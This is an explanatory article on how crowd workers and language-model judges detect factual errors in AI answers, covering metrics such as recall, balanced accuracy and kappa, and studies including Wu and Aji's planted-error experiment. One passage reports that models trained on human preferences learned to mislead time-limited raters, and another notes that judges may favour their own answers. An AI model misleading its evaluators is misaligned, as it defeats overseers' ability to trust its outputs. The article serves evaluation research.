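# Language-model judges and crowd workers as fact-checkers of AI answers: what each detects and where the judges fail

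## The task of finding false statements in AI answers, and how success is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in fluent prose, but some of what they write is false. A false statement, such as a wrong date, is often hard to tell from a true one by reading it. Measuring how often a model is wrong therefore requires a person or a program to grade its answers.

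Many graders are crowd workers, whom a company recruits through an online platform and pays by the task. They usually have no special training. Some projects instead hire expert annotators, chosen for their education or knowledge of the subject. A growing share of the work goes to judges, which are language models instructed to grade or compare answers, usually ones written by another model. Judges are attractive because they can grade a very large number of answers and apply the same instructions to each, as noted in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes.

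The grades serve to rank models and to train them. In training, the developer adjusts a model so that answers like the highly rated ones become more likely. If a grader overlooks a false date, the answer wrongly counts in the model's favor in the ranking, and training does not discourage the error.

### Choosing between answers and marking errors

In one common format, the grader sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, note that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to give an absolute score. Some projects allow ties or ask how much better the preferred answer is. Graders for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preferences, must say whether one answer is slightly better, better or much better than the other and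 justify the choice in a sentence or two. They may also declare neither answer valid, but only for egregious failures. A formula borrowed from chess can turn many such comparisons into a rating for each model.

A preference for one of two answers does not show whether that answer is more accurate, since it may have been chosen because it was longer or better written. The preferred answer can also contain errors, because one answer may be preferred even when both are false.

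The alternative is to grade one answer at a time. The grader may give it a single score, say from 1 to 7, but *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) lists the known problems with this: one person's 5 is another's 6, and a single score can miss small differences that a comparison would show. For finding false statements, it is more useful to have the grader mark each error. *AutoData* (2026), a work on choosing training text for language models, includes an instruction for a model to do this. The model must quote the exact words that are wrong and briefly explain why. It may list only errors in checkable matters such as dates, numbers, names, events and attributions, and must leave out opinions, clumsy grammar and vague generalizations. When unsure, it must list nothing, because under this instruction a false alarm is worse than a miss. Someone checking medical advice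 might well reverse that priority.

Checkers can mark individual claims, which are single statements that can be checked on their own. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" makes at least three claims: where she was born, when she was born and how many Nobel Prizes she won. Smaller units take more effort to mark, but *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on checking medical answers, cautions that a verdict on the whole answer can hide errors in its details.

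### True of the world, or supported by the source

A "correct" answer can mean one that agrees with a given source or one that is true. Suppose a user gives an assistant a museum leaflet that misprints the year the Eiffel Tower was finished as 1899 instead of 1889, then asks when it was finished. If the assistant answers "1899", it agrees with the leaflet but is wrong. The answer "1889", drawn from general knowledge, would be true even though the leaflet doesn't support it.

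A statement is factually correct if it is true of the world, and grounded if a source text supports it, whether or not that source is right. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test grounding by putting "According to" and the source's name in front of the statement and asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the result. "According to the leaflet, builders finished the tower in 1899" passes if the leaflet says so. They deliberately leave truth out of the test and treat the quality of the source as a separate matter to measure. They also tie each statement to a time, which matters for truth as well, because "the current president" refers to different people in different years.

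Papers differ in what they call a "hallucination". *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), uses the word only for text that departs from the user's input or the model's training data, and uses "factuality" for agreement with established knowledge. Other papers also use "hallucination" for text that contradicts established knowledge.

When the source is only a short reference answer, confusing grounding with factual accuracy can cause correct answers to be counted as errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two criteria. Under the grounding criterion, which the paper calls reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual criterion, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific, checkable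 claim is untrue. If the reference answer is "1889", then "1889" passes both criteria and "1899" fails both. "1889, in Lyon" also fails both because the added place is wrong. "1889, in Paris" passes the factual criterion because the addition is true, but it fails the grounding criterion because the reference does not mention Paris.

Which criterion is better depends on the task. A summary of a contract should include only information from the contract, leaving out even true statements from elsewhere, but someone who asks a chatbot for a historical date wants the correct date.

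### Obvious errors and subtle ones

Readers can spot some false statements with common sense but have to look others up. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had a model write deliberately flawed answers to everyday questions. One answer about coping with stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day. Another answer to the same question suggests meditation under a professional called John Zen, an invented name. Nothing in the wording is odd, so a reader can only catch the error by looking him up. Wu and Aji class advice like the coffee as a major error and fabricated names or wrong numbers as minor ones.

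"Minor" refers to the size of the change to the text, and a minor error can still be harmful. Writing a dose as 50 milligrams instead of 5, for example, adds a single character. Subtle errors like this, where a date, name or number is changed in an otherwise accurate passage, make the task hard. Findeis and colleagues observe that a grader comparing two long, fact-filled answers can easily miss one false statement and judge by the quality of the writing instead.

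Subtle errors are also convenient for testing a grader, because an experimenter who changes 1889 to 1899 in a correct answer knows what the right verdict is. But planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make by themselves. A swapped date can conflict with the rest of the paragraph, which doesn't happen when a model has written the whole paragraph to fit its own mistake.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

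Scoring a grader requires answers with reference labels, which are the verdicts treated as correct in the test. For example, a test might have 100 answers, 20 with an error and 80 without. Suppose a judge flags 14 of the 20 faulty answers and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 sound ones.

Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. Precision is the share of its flags that point to a real error, here 14 out of 22, or 64%. A judge with low recall misses many errors, and people using one with low precision spend time checking false alarms.

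Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide here. The judge is right about 14 faulty and 72 sound answers, which makes 86%. A rater who passes everything without reading a word is right about all 80 sound answers and scores 80%, having found nothing. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage. It is the mean of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone:

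balanced accuracy = (14/20 + 72/80) / 2 = (70% + 90%) / 2 = 80%

The idle rater gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as someone who tosses a coin over each answer.

The last measure, kappa, comes from the study of agreement between annotators. Two people who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time without having checked anything, so kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the formula, in which A<sub>o</sub> stands for the observed agreement and A<sub>e</sub> for the agreement expected by chance:

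kappa = (A<sub>o</sub> − A<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>e</sub>)

The judge and the reference labels agree on 86 of the 100 answers. The judge flags 22% of them and the labels mark 20% as faulty, so by chance both would flag 0.22 × 0.20 = 4.4% and both would pass 0.78 × 0.80 = 62.4%. The expected agreement by chance is therefore 66.8%, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.58. Kappa is 0 for the idle rater and would be 1 for perfect agreement.

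Most of these figures depend on how common errors are in the test set. The results below are for the same judge, which catches 70% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, on three test sets with different shares of faulty answers.

| Share of answers with an error | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of passing everything | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 80% |
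| 20% | 64% | 86% | 80% | 0.58 | 80% |
| 5% | 27% | 89% | 95% | 0.34 | 80% |

When only one answer in twenty is faulty, nearly three in four of the judge's flags are false alarms, and a rater who flags nothing is more accurate than the judge. Two equally good judges may therefore have a precision of 64% in one study and 27% in another because the share of faulty answers differs. Recall and balanced accuracy don't depend on that share, provided that the errors are equally hard to spot.

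This stability is one reason why *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that measure for choosing a judge. Another is that balanced accuracy determines how well a judge separates models with different error rates. If one model errs in 20% of its answers and another in 30%, the judge would flag 22% of the first model's answers and 28% of the second's. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. The gap is multiplied by 0.6, which is twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 50%, this factor is zero, and the judge reports the same rate for every model. Otherwise, someone who knows both of the judge's error rates can calculate the models' true error rates. The argument assumes that the judge treats both models alike, but Collot and colleagues warn that judges may favor answers from themselves or from related models.

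Judges with the same balanced accuracy can still make very different errors. Another judge might catch 19 of the 20 faulty answers and wrongly flag 28 of the 80 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy is also 80%, but its precision is only 40%. That judge would probably be the better choice for screening drug information and the worse one for a newsroom with one overworked editor.

Choosing the better of two answers is simpler to score. If the test is built so that exactly one answer is right and the grader must pick one, random guessing is right 50% of the time, and accuracy is a sufficient measure.

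When a judge marks individual errors, its score depends on whether recall is counted by answer or by error. If an answer contains three errors and the judge finds one, recall is 100% by answer and 33% by error. A judge may also flag a faulty answer for the wrong reason, objecting to a correct name and overlooking the false date beside it, so someone has to decide whether each complaint points at a real error. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports results from two ways of deciding this, because they disagree. The strict method requires the quoted words to overlap, and the generous one lets a small model decide.

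### Why agreement does not show that annotators are right

Suppose two hurried crowd workers judge the same 100 answers by style, and 20 of the answers contain errors. Both workers flag the same five answers, which are clumsy but accurate, and pass the other 95. Their kappa is 1 because they agree on every item, but their recall is zero and their balanced accuracy is about 47%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from a coin flip.

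Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". Low agreement means that some annotators are mistaken or that the instructions do not fit the material, but high agreement shows only that the annotators apply the same standard. Likewise, a judge's high agreement with people shows only that it applies the same standard as they do. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, argues that a judge's agreement figure cannot be interpreted without knowing which people it agreed with.

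Reference labels are also somebody's verdicts, so they can be wrong. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that "true" in their definition means true according to their annotators' procedure. Suppose that 5 of the judge's 8 false alarms in the example were real errors that the labelers had missed. Then 19 of the judge's 22 flags would be correct, and its precision would rise from 64% to 86% without any change in the judge.

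### The decisions to make, in order

NAAIMES advises evaluators to settle the purpose first and then what exactly they want to measure, and to treat the choice of automated grading as a separate step that needs its own justification. For checking facts, that gives roughly this sequence:

1. Decide what the verdicts are for. Ranking models, training one and stopping bad answers before they reach a reader put different prices on a miss and a false alarm.
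2. Choose between factual correctness and grounding, and write the choice into the instructions, including what to do with true statements that the source does not contain.
3. Choose who checks: crowd workers, expert annotators, a judge or some combination. The subject matters here, and so does the number of answers.
4. Fix the format and the unit. A preference between two answers will not yield a list of errors, however many graders give one.
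5. Decide what the checker may see besides the answer, such as the question, the source text, a reference answer or the results of a web search. A checker without the source cannot test grounding at all.
6. Test the checker on a representative sample with trustworthy labels before relying on it, and report recall and the false-alarm rate along with any single score. Answers that served to tune a judge's instructions should not also serve to grade it.
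7. Settle beforehand what happens when checkers disagree, or when one abstains because it is unsure or lacks evidence. A majority vote is cheap, but it would have upheld the two hurried crowd workers. Adjudication, a further and more careful check of the disputed item, costs more and needs someone who can look up the facts.

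## Why crowd workers let factual errors pass

Crowd workers have good reasons to rate answers by style. Anyone who reads an answer can tell whether it is fluent and on topic, but to find out whether it is true, the reader has to pick out each claim, search for a source, decide whether to trust it, and compare the claim with it.

Two studies of workers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, show how much longer it takes to check facts than to judge other qualities of an answer. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) had workers compare pairs of answers, each about 270 words long, on seven points such as coherence and coverage. The workers took 100 seconds per pair on average. The seven points did not include factual correctness, because judging it requires a close comparison of each answer with its sources. In *Human-AI Complementarity*,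 Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had workers search the web to decide whether a single sentence by Google's chatbot Gemini was accurate, which took almost two and a half minutes per sentence. At that pace, checking an answer of a dozen sentences would take nearly half an hour.

Few rating projects pay workers to spend half an hour on an item. Many offer a flat fee per item, which encourages speed over accuracy, according to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators.

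### Which errors lower the overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined what crowd workers notice in this kind of task. They collected 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models of the time wrote most of them, and the rest were the reference texts that came with the datasets. Prolific workers looked for ten kinds of error in each text and answered yes or no for each kind:

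- factual errors
- misstatements of what the request said
- self-contradiction
- irrelevant material
- wrong format or length
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- faulty grammar or spelling
- harmful content
- behavior outside a chatbot's limits, such as offering to make a phone call

A separate group of workers scored each text overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts this score from the marked errors. Each kind of error has a weight, the number of points the predicted score drops when that error is present. Refusals had by far the largest weight. Factual errors and misstatements of the request also lowered the score, but by much less. Four kinds of error had no weight, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the data could hardly have shown their effect.

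The low weight for factual errors could mean that the people giving overall scores noticed false statements but didn't mind them much, or that they didn't notice them. The regression can't separate these explanations because its error marks also came from crowd workers, who missed errors themselves. Inconsistent marking also tends to shrink a weight, and workers were least consistent about facts. Their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals on Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa that works better when some verdicts are rare.

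Workers had instructions to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but the pay left little time for it. They received £0.60 for each pair of texts, and their median earnings were more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker must have spent less than three minutes reading two texts and answering a list of questions about each. A worker who took fifteen minutes to look things up would have earned £2.40 an hour.

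### Why an off-topic answer seems false

Inattention alone does not explain the results. To check that workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one of the two texts with the same model's response to a different request. Workers rated the misplaced text lower than the other more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading.

Workers also rated the misplaced texts as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though the instructions said that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality. A correct recipe for sloe gin, for example, should pass even under a question about bicycle repair. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which workers' first impression of a response influences all their other ratings. Some workers may instead have misread the task. A description of one product looks false to someone who thinks it describes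 the different product named in the request. In either case, the factuality ratings partly measured something other than whether the text was true.

A good first impression can also hide real errors. For a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 texts, most of them with an added instruction about style. The instruction asked the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Crowd workers marked errors as before, without seeing the instructions. Because the instructions might change how many errors the texts contained, the three authors carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

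| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

If the authors were right and their sample was typical, the crowd caught at most 21% of the factual errors in ordinary texts, even if all its flags were correct. The maximum was 9% for assertive texts and 57% for cautious ones. Complexity made little difference to the crowd's marks.

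The procedure for combining marks lowered the crowd's figures somewhat. In the first experiment, four workers marked each text and the most common verdict counted, so an error that only one of them noticed was not counted. The second experiment used a similar procedure.

The main weakness is that the "expert" labels came from the authors, who had designed the experiment and could easily recognize an assertive text. They acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Being stricter than the crowd would explain a gap in every row, but not why the gap was four times as wide for assertive texts as for cautious ones, unless they were also stricter with assertive texts. Each row also rests on only about 60 of the authors' verdicts, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three texts and could be chance. The difference between the crowd and the authors is too large to dismiss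 as chance.

Workers also preferred assertive texts, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since a good answer may come across as confident because it is good. But a developer who trains a model on such scores may be rewarding confidence along with quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that raters with a few minutes per item accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained on human preferences than before.

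### Poor working conditions or inability to check

People who rush through a long questionnaire may still be able to check facts under better conditions. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained workers with the right incentives might do better.

Jain and colleagues paid workers by the hour, asked about one sentence at a time, explained why the work mattered and told workers to put quality before quantity. Workers had to pass a short quiz on the instructions before starting. The reference labels came from a majority of three raters with special training in fact-checking. Across 1,918 sentences, the individual verdicts of 475 workers matched those labels 75.1% of the time. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of workers, after many had practiced on similar tasks, accuracy was 82.7%. An AI checker with web search, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 87.7%.

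Ordinary crowd workers can evidently check facts, and they seem to improve with practice, although part of the gain may have come from weaker workers dropping out. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show how many of the false sentences the workers caught.

Offering workers a bonus for accuracy made little difference overall. Jain and colleagues promised some workers double pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were correct. On 280 sentences for which the AI checker's verdict was uncertain, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus did seem to help with the sentences that the AI checker got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%.

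Even good pay doesn't always make workers check carefully. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 Prolific workers to compare short AI-written hotel advertisements with longer hotel descriptions and mark anything the description did not support. This task tests grounding, so the workers had all the evidence in front of them. They earned £8 an hour, plus another £4.60 an hour if they passed two deliberately easy checks. One check was an advertisement for a hotel in Dubai that promised views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed both checks.

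The most common mistake in this study was marking a passage that contained no error. The company's own specialists reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. Workers did worst on long descriptions, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that those who couldn't quickly find a detail in the text declared it unsupported. Hurried workers may therefore pass false statements when they judge by impression and flag true ones when they have to search for support.

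### Giving workers evidence

If searching takes the most effort, a project can do some of it for the workers, but they may not use the results. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, gave 200 Prolific workers statements, mostly from American politics, that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Each statement came with a list of web pages. Half the workers could open the full pages, and the other half saw summaries by a small language model, Llama 3 8B.

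Individual workers in both groups chose the same level as PolitiFact's experts 31% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from random guessing among six levels. Many of the mistakes were serious. In 71 of 200 ratings of statements that the experts had called false or worse, workers with the full pages judged the statement at least half true. Workers with the summaries took about 13% less time, with no measurable loss of accuracy. In both groups, about 85% of workers opened only one link per statement, yet in most ratings workers described the evidence as very or extremely useful.

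Placing the evidence beside the claim may encourage people to read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowd workers an AI system's verdict on a claim, with two source documents they could open in the same window. The workers had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They named the documents as their most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong, but relied on them less when the system also explained its verdict. Such self-reports are weak proof of careful reading, since Roitero's workers praised evidence they had barely opened.

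Jain and colleagues measured accuracy instead, and varied how much of their AI checker's work the raters saw. On the 280 difficult sentences, raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help. This was the only kind of help that raised overall accuracy significantly. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts were warned that it could be wrong. They still did worse on sentences it had misjudged, which roughly canceled out their gains on sentences it had judged correctly.

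*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside fact-checking. Seeing a model's two candidate answers improved people's performance by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but did not improve it significantly when the model was wrong.

Once Jain's raters had more practice, even plain evidence stopped helping them, and the checker's full output, including its stated confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that suits beginners therefore needs to be retested as they become more skilled.

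### Workers who ask a chatbot

Some workers consult a language model without being asked to. A label that looks human may then come from a model whose name and version nobody recorded. Anyone who tests a judge against such labels is comparing one model with another, and the two may make the same mistakes.

How often crowd workers use language models depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones with 250 American participants in July and August 2025. They flagged people who had copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who had pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older platform. The method cannot prove that anyone used a model, and it misses people who retyped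 an answer from another screen. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models to answer open questions, so 8% may be too low.

When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific workers not to use AI, the number they flagged for using it fell from four in 50 to none, which could be chance. After they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of workers still used a model. Also, 29.4% of the responses were now worthless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

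These figures concern written answers, whereas rating is mostly clicking. On a multiple-choice question about the survey's text, 67% of the suspected AI users answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although leading chatbots answered it easily. Xu and Malkin infer that some people used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. If so, a polished written justification is not evidence that the worker checked anything before choosing a rating. Workers may now hand over the clicking as well, using programs that can fill in a whole web form by themselves, which were not widely available in mid-2025.

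### Changing the rating task

The best-supported change is to ask workers about facts separately, because factual errors barely affect an overall score. The order of questions also matters. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, people who had just looked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did. Asking about one sentence at a time also seems wise, because it gives workers a manageable amount to check and removes some of the surrounding rhetoric. The evidence for this is indirect, because Jain's workers had hourly pay and a tutorial as well as shorter texts, and it is unclear how much each contributed.

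Payment should cover the time that checking takes. *Counting on Consensus* recommends measuring how long the work takes and using that to set fair hourly pay, with more for complex items. It also recommends avoiding tight time limits. Given Jain's results, a bonus for accuracy is a weak substitute for practice.

Projects can also select their workers with hidden test questions. In an experiment on choosing the better of two answers, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) found that workers who got all the hidden questions right were more accurate on the remaining items. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used a qualification task to choose Prolific workers, who then marked errors in AI-written texts. Language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made errors at a similar rate to these workers.

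A test for fact-checkers has to resemble the real task. The crowd workers in Hosking's study almost always spotted a response to the wrong question but missed most of the factual errors that the authors found. A better test would be a plausible but wrong date that workers can catch only by searching.

Having several people check each item also helps. Jain and colleagues raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% by taking the majority verdict and counting ties as inaccurate. But the majority can outvote the one person who looked up the date. Where a missed error would have serious consequences, it therefore makes more sense to send every item with even one flag to adjudication, if the budget allows for the false alarms.

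Workers should get sources and quotations without an AI verdict, especially when their labels will be used to test a model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowd workers saw a language model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but their labels moved toward the model's. The model appeared much more accurate when measured against those labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 in some categories.

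## An experiment with planted errors: crowd workers, experts and GPT-4

In 2023, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and two AI judges to choose the better answer from each pair they were shown. Each pair contained either two deliberately flawed answers or a flawed one and a correct one.

Wu and Aji took 40 questions from a public set of 80 used to compare chatbots. They dropped the questions on math, coding and numerical estimation, which take extra effort to check, and the creative tasks, which depend more on taste. Most people could answer the remaining questions, such as how to deal with stress.

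GPT-4 then wrote twelve answers to each question, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length there was:

- a correct answer
- an answer with one minor factual error
- an answer with about three minor factual errors
- an answer with about three major factual errors
- a correct answer with spelling mistakes, as if by an advanced learner of English
- a correct answer with frequent grammatical mistakes, as if by an intermediate learner

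Wu and Aji read all 480 answers and edited those in which GPT-4 had not followed the instructions.

The answer about stress that names the invented John Zen has minor errors, and the one that recommends ten cups of coffee a day has major ones. The coffee answer also suggests at least five hours of binge-watching and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Readers can reject Floga without looking anything up, so a low rating for such answers is weak evidence that the rater checked facts.

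Twelve kinds of answer make 66 possible pairs. Showing each pair in both orders for 40 questions gave 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji recruited 377 American workers on Mechanical Turk, all with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99%. The workers chose the better answer or declared a tie, and the website made them wait 20 seconds before they could submit. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons, at about two minutes each. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but were not required to know the subject or have training in checking facts.

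The AI judges were the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model. Their instructions were to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. They received only the question and the two answers, with no sources to check the answers against.

### From verdicts to ratings

Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each kind of answer counts as a player and starts at 1000 points. Before a comparison between A and B, the ratings R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> give an expected score for A:

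E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

The actual score S<sub>A</sub> is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The rating then moves toward the result:

new R<sub>A</sub> = R<sub>A</sub> + 32 × (S<sub>A</sub> − E<sub>A</sub>)

If both players are rated 1000, the expected score is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points. A favorite with an expected score of 0.97 gains one point for a win and loses 31 for a loss. Because the final ratings depend somewhat on the order of the comparisons, Wu and Aji repeated the calculation in 10,000 random orders.

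Reversing the first formula converts a gap between two ratings into a win rate. The crowd rated long correct answers at 1091 and long answers with several major errors at 1025. The 66-point gap gives the long correct answers a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−66/400</sup>), or 59%. The table shows how often, by this calculation, a long correct answer would beat each of six other kinds of answer.

| Rival answer | Crowd | Experts | Claude-1 | GPT-4 |
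|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, one minor error | 52% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| Long, several minor errors | 58% | 69% | 69% | 83% |
| Long, several major errors | 59% | 83% | 88% | 97% |
| Long, correct, with spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% | 75% | 82% |
| Long, correct, with frequent grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% | 92% | 98% |
| Short, correct | 67% | 68% | 82% | 90% |

These percentages are calculated from the fitted ratings, not counted from the raters' choices. Each rating pools the results against all eleven rivals, and a tie counts as half a win, so the crowd's 59% could mean 59 wins in 100 or 18 wins and 82 ties. Ratings of this kind can also make the verdicts look more consistent than they are. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found that on another benchmark, converting judges' verdicts to Elo-style ratings produced very stable rankings while concealing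 much of the uncertainty in the verdicts.

With that caution, GPT-4 and Claude-1 separated correct answers from those with major errors far better than the crowd did, and somewhat better than the experts. A single minor error made little difference to any rater's choices. If raters picked the correct answer whenever they noticed the error and otherwise chose at random, GPT-4's 60% would mean that it noticed about one minor error in five, and the crowd's 52% would mean about one in twenty. These estimates are rough, because raters may also have noticed an error and thought it unimportant, but they suggest that neither GPT-4 nor the crowd detected minor errors reliably.

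The answers in the last three rows contain no false statements, so those rows matter as much as the first three. Crowd workers penalized halving the length of a correct answer more than adding three major errors to it. Both AI judges penalized bad grammar slightly more than major errors. Only the experts treated major errors as the worst of these faults.

### When length outweighs accuracy

GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors at 1206 and short correct answers at 1096, so the flawed answer would win 65% of the time. The figure was 68% for Claude-1 and 59% for the crowd. The experts rated the two kinds about equally.

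A judge may prefer a flawed answer because it misses the errors, or because it detects them but gives more weight to the extra detail. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found that the second also happens. GPT-4 sometimes detected factual errors in a long answer with several major ones and still preferred it to the short correct answer. The ratings imply that GPT-4 would choose the short correct answer in 79% of those comparisons.

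The instructions listed level of detail as a criterion, and a 100-word answer with three small errors may well contain more true statements than a flawless 50-word one. GPT-4's preference is therefore defensible as a judgment of overall quality, but it is useless for finding errors because it doesn't show the ones GPT-4 did notice.

### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji then replaced the single question with three: which answer was more accurate, which was more helpful, and which was better written. They gave GPT-4 the three questions first in separate prompts and then together in one. The table gives the implied share of comparisons in which GPT-4 would choose a short correct answer over a long flawed one.

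| Question to GPT-4 | Long, one minor error | Long, several minor errors | Long, several major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 14% | 35% | 79% |
| Which is more accurate? (combined prompt) | 39% | 63% | 88% |
| Which is more accurate? (separate prompt) | 55% | 72% | 89% |

With the separate prompt, GPT-4 rated short correct answers at 1158 for accuracy and long answers with several minor errors at 993, the reverse of its overall order. With the combined prompt, it reversed the order only in part and still favored a long answer with one minor error over a short correct one. Wu and Aji suspect that the criteria influence one another when a judge scores them together, even if the prompt includes an instruction to treat them independently.

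Asking GPT-4 about accuracy separately reduced the advantage of longer answers, but there is no sign that it helped GPT-4 notice subtle errors. Between two long answers, one correct and one with a single minor error, GPT-4 would choose the correct one 61% of the time when asked only about accuracy and 60% of the time when asked about overall quality.

It also did not remove the influence of style. GPT-4 gave long, correct answers with bad grammar an accuracy rating of 1018, well below the 1120 it gave long answers with a minor error. Some of the bad grammar may have obscured the meaning. Otherwise, this looks like the halo effect that Hosking and colleagues suspected in crowd workers, where a poor impression of the language lowers the rating for facts.

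The separate question about accuracy barely helped the crowd workers, who still had to find an error before they could report it. They rated short answers with several major errors at 955 for accuracy and short correct ones at 963, practically a tie. They rated long answers with several minor errors higher than either, at 1036.

Wu and Aji headed their discussion of these results "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" That is reasonable advice about workers who see two whole answers, do not have to look anything up and can move on after 20 seconds. It goes too far as general advice, because the workers Jain and colleagues paid by the hour to search the web agreed with trained fact-checkers on three sentences in four.

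### How much the comparison proves

GPT-4 wrote the answers that it later judged, and models may rate their own writing too highly. Wu and Aji therefore added Claude-1 as a judge, and its ratings followed much the same pattern with smaller gaps. Favoritism is also less of a concern because GPT-4 wrote both the correct and the flawed answers.

A more serious concern is that GPT-4 produced the errors, apart from the changes that Wu and Aji made by hand. The prompts told it to put false statements into an answer and to list and explain each one, so these were errors that GPT-4 could describe as errors. When a model makes an error because it has learned something false, a judge built on the same model is likely to miss it. The 97% for major errors may be a poor measure of how well GPT-4 would catch errors of that kind.

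Another reason the experts' figures are uncertain is that each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, compared with 880 in the full set. A share based on 33 comparisons has a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points. The ratings also start at 1000 and take many comparisons to move apart, so the experts may have distinguished the answers better than their ratings suggest. The difference between 83% and 97% is therefore not enough to conclude that GPT-4 beat the experts at spotting major errors.

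Agreement on individual comparisons was very low, with a kappa of 0.08 between crowd workers and experts and 0.09 between experts and GPT-4. Groups that agree this little can still both rate correct answers highest, because averaging over many comparisons cancels much of the randomness in single verdicts and can reveal a weak shared tendency. Some of the disagreement had nothing to do with quality. The humans declared more ties, and the experts tended to favor the second answer while GPT-4 tended to favor the first.

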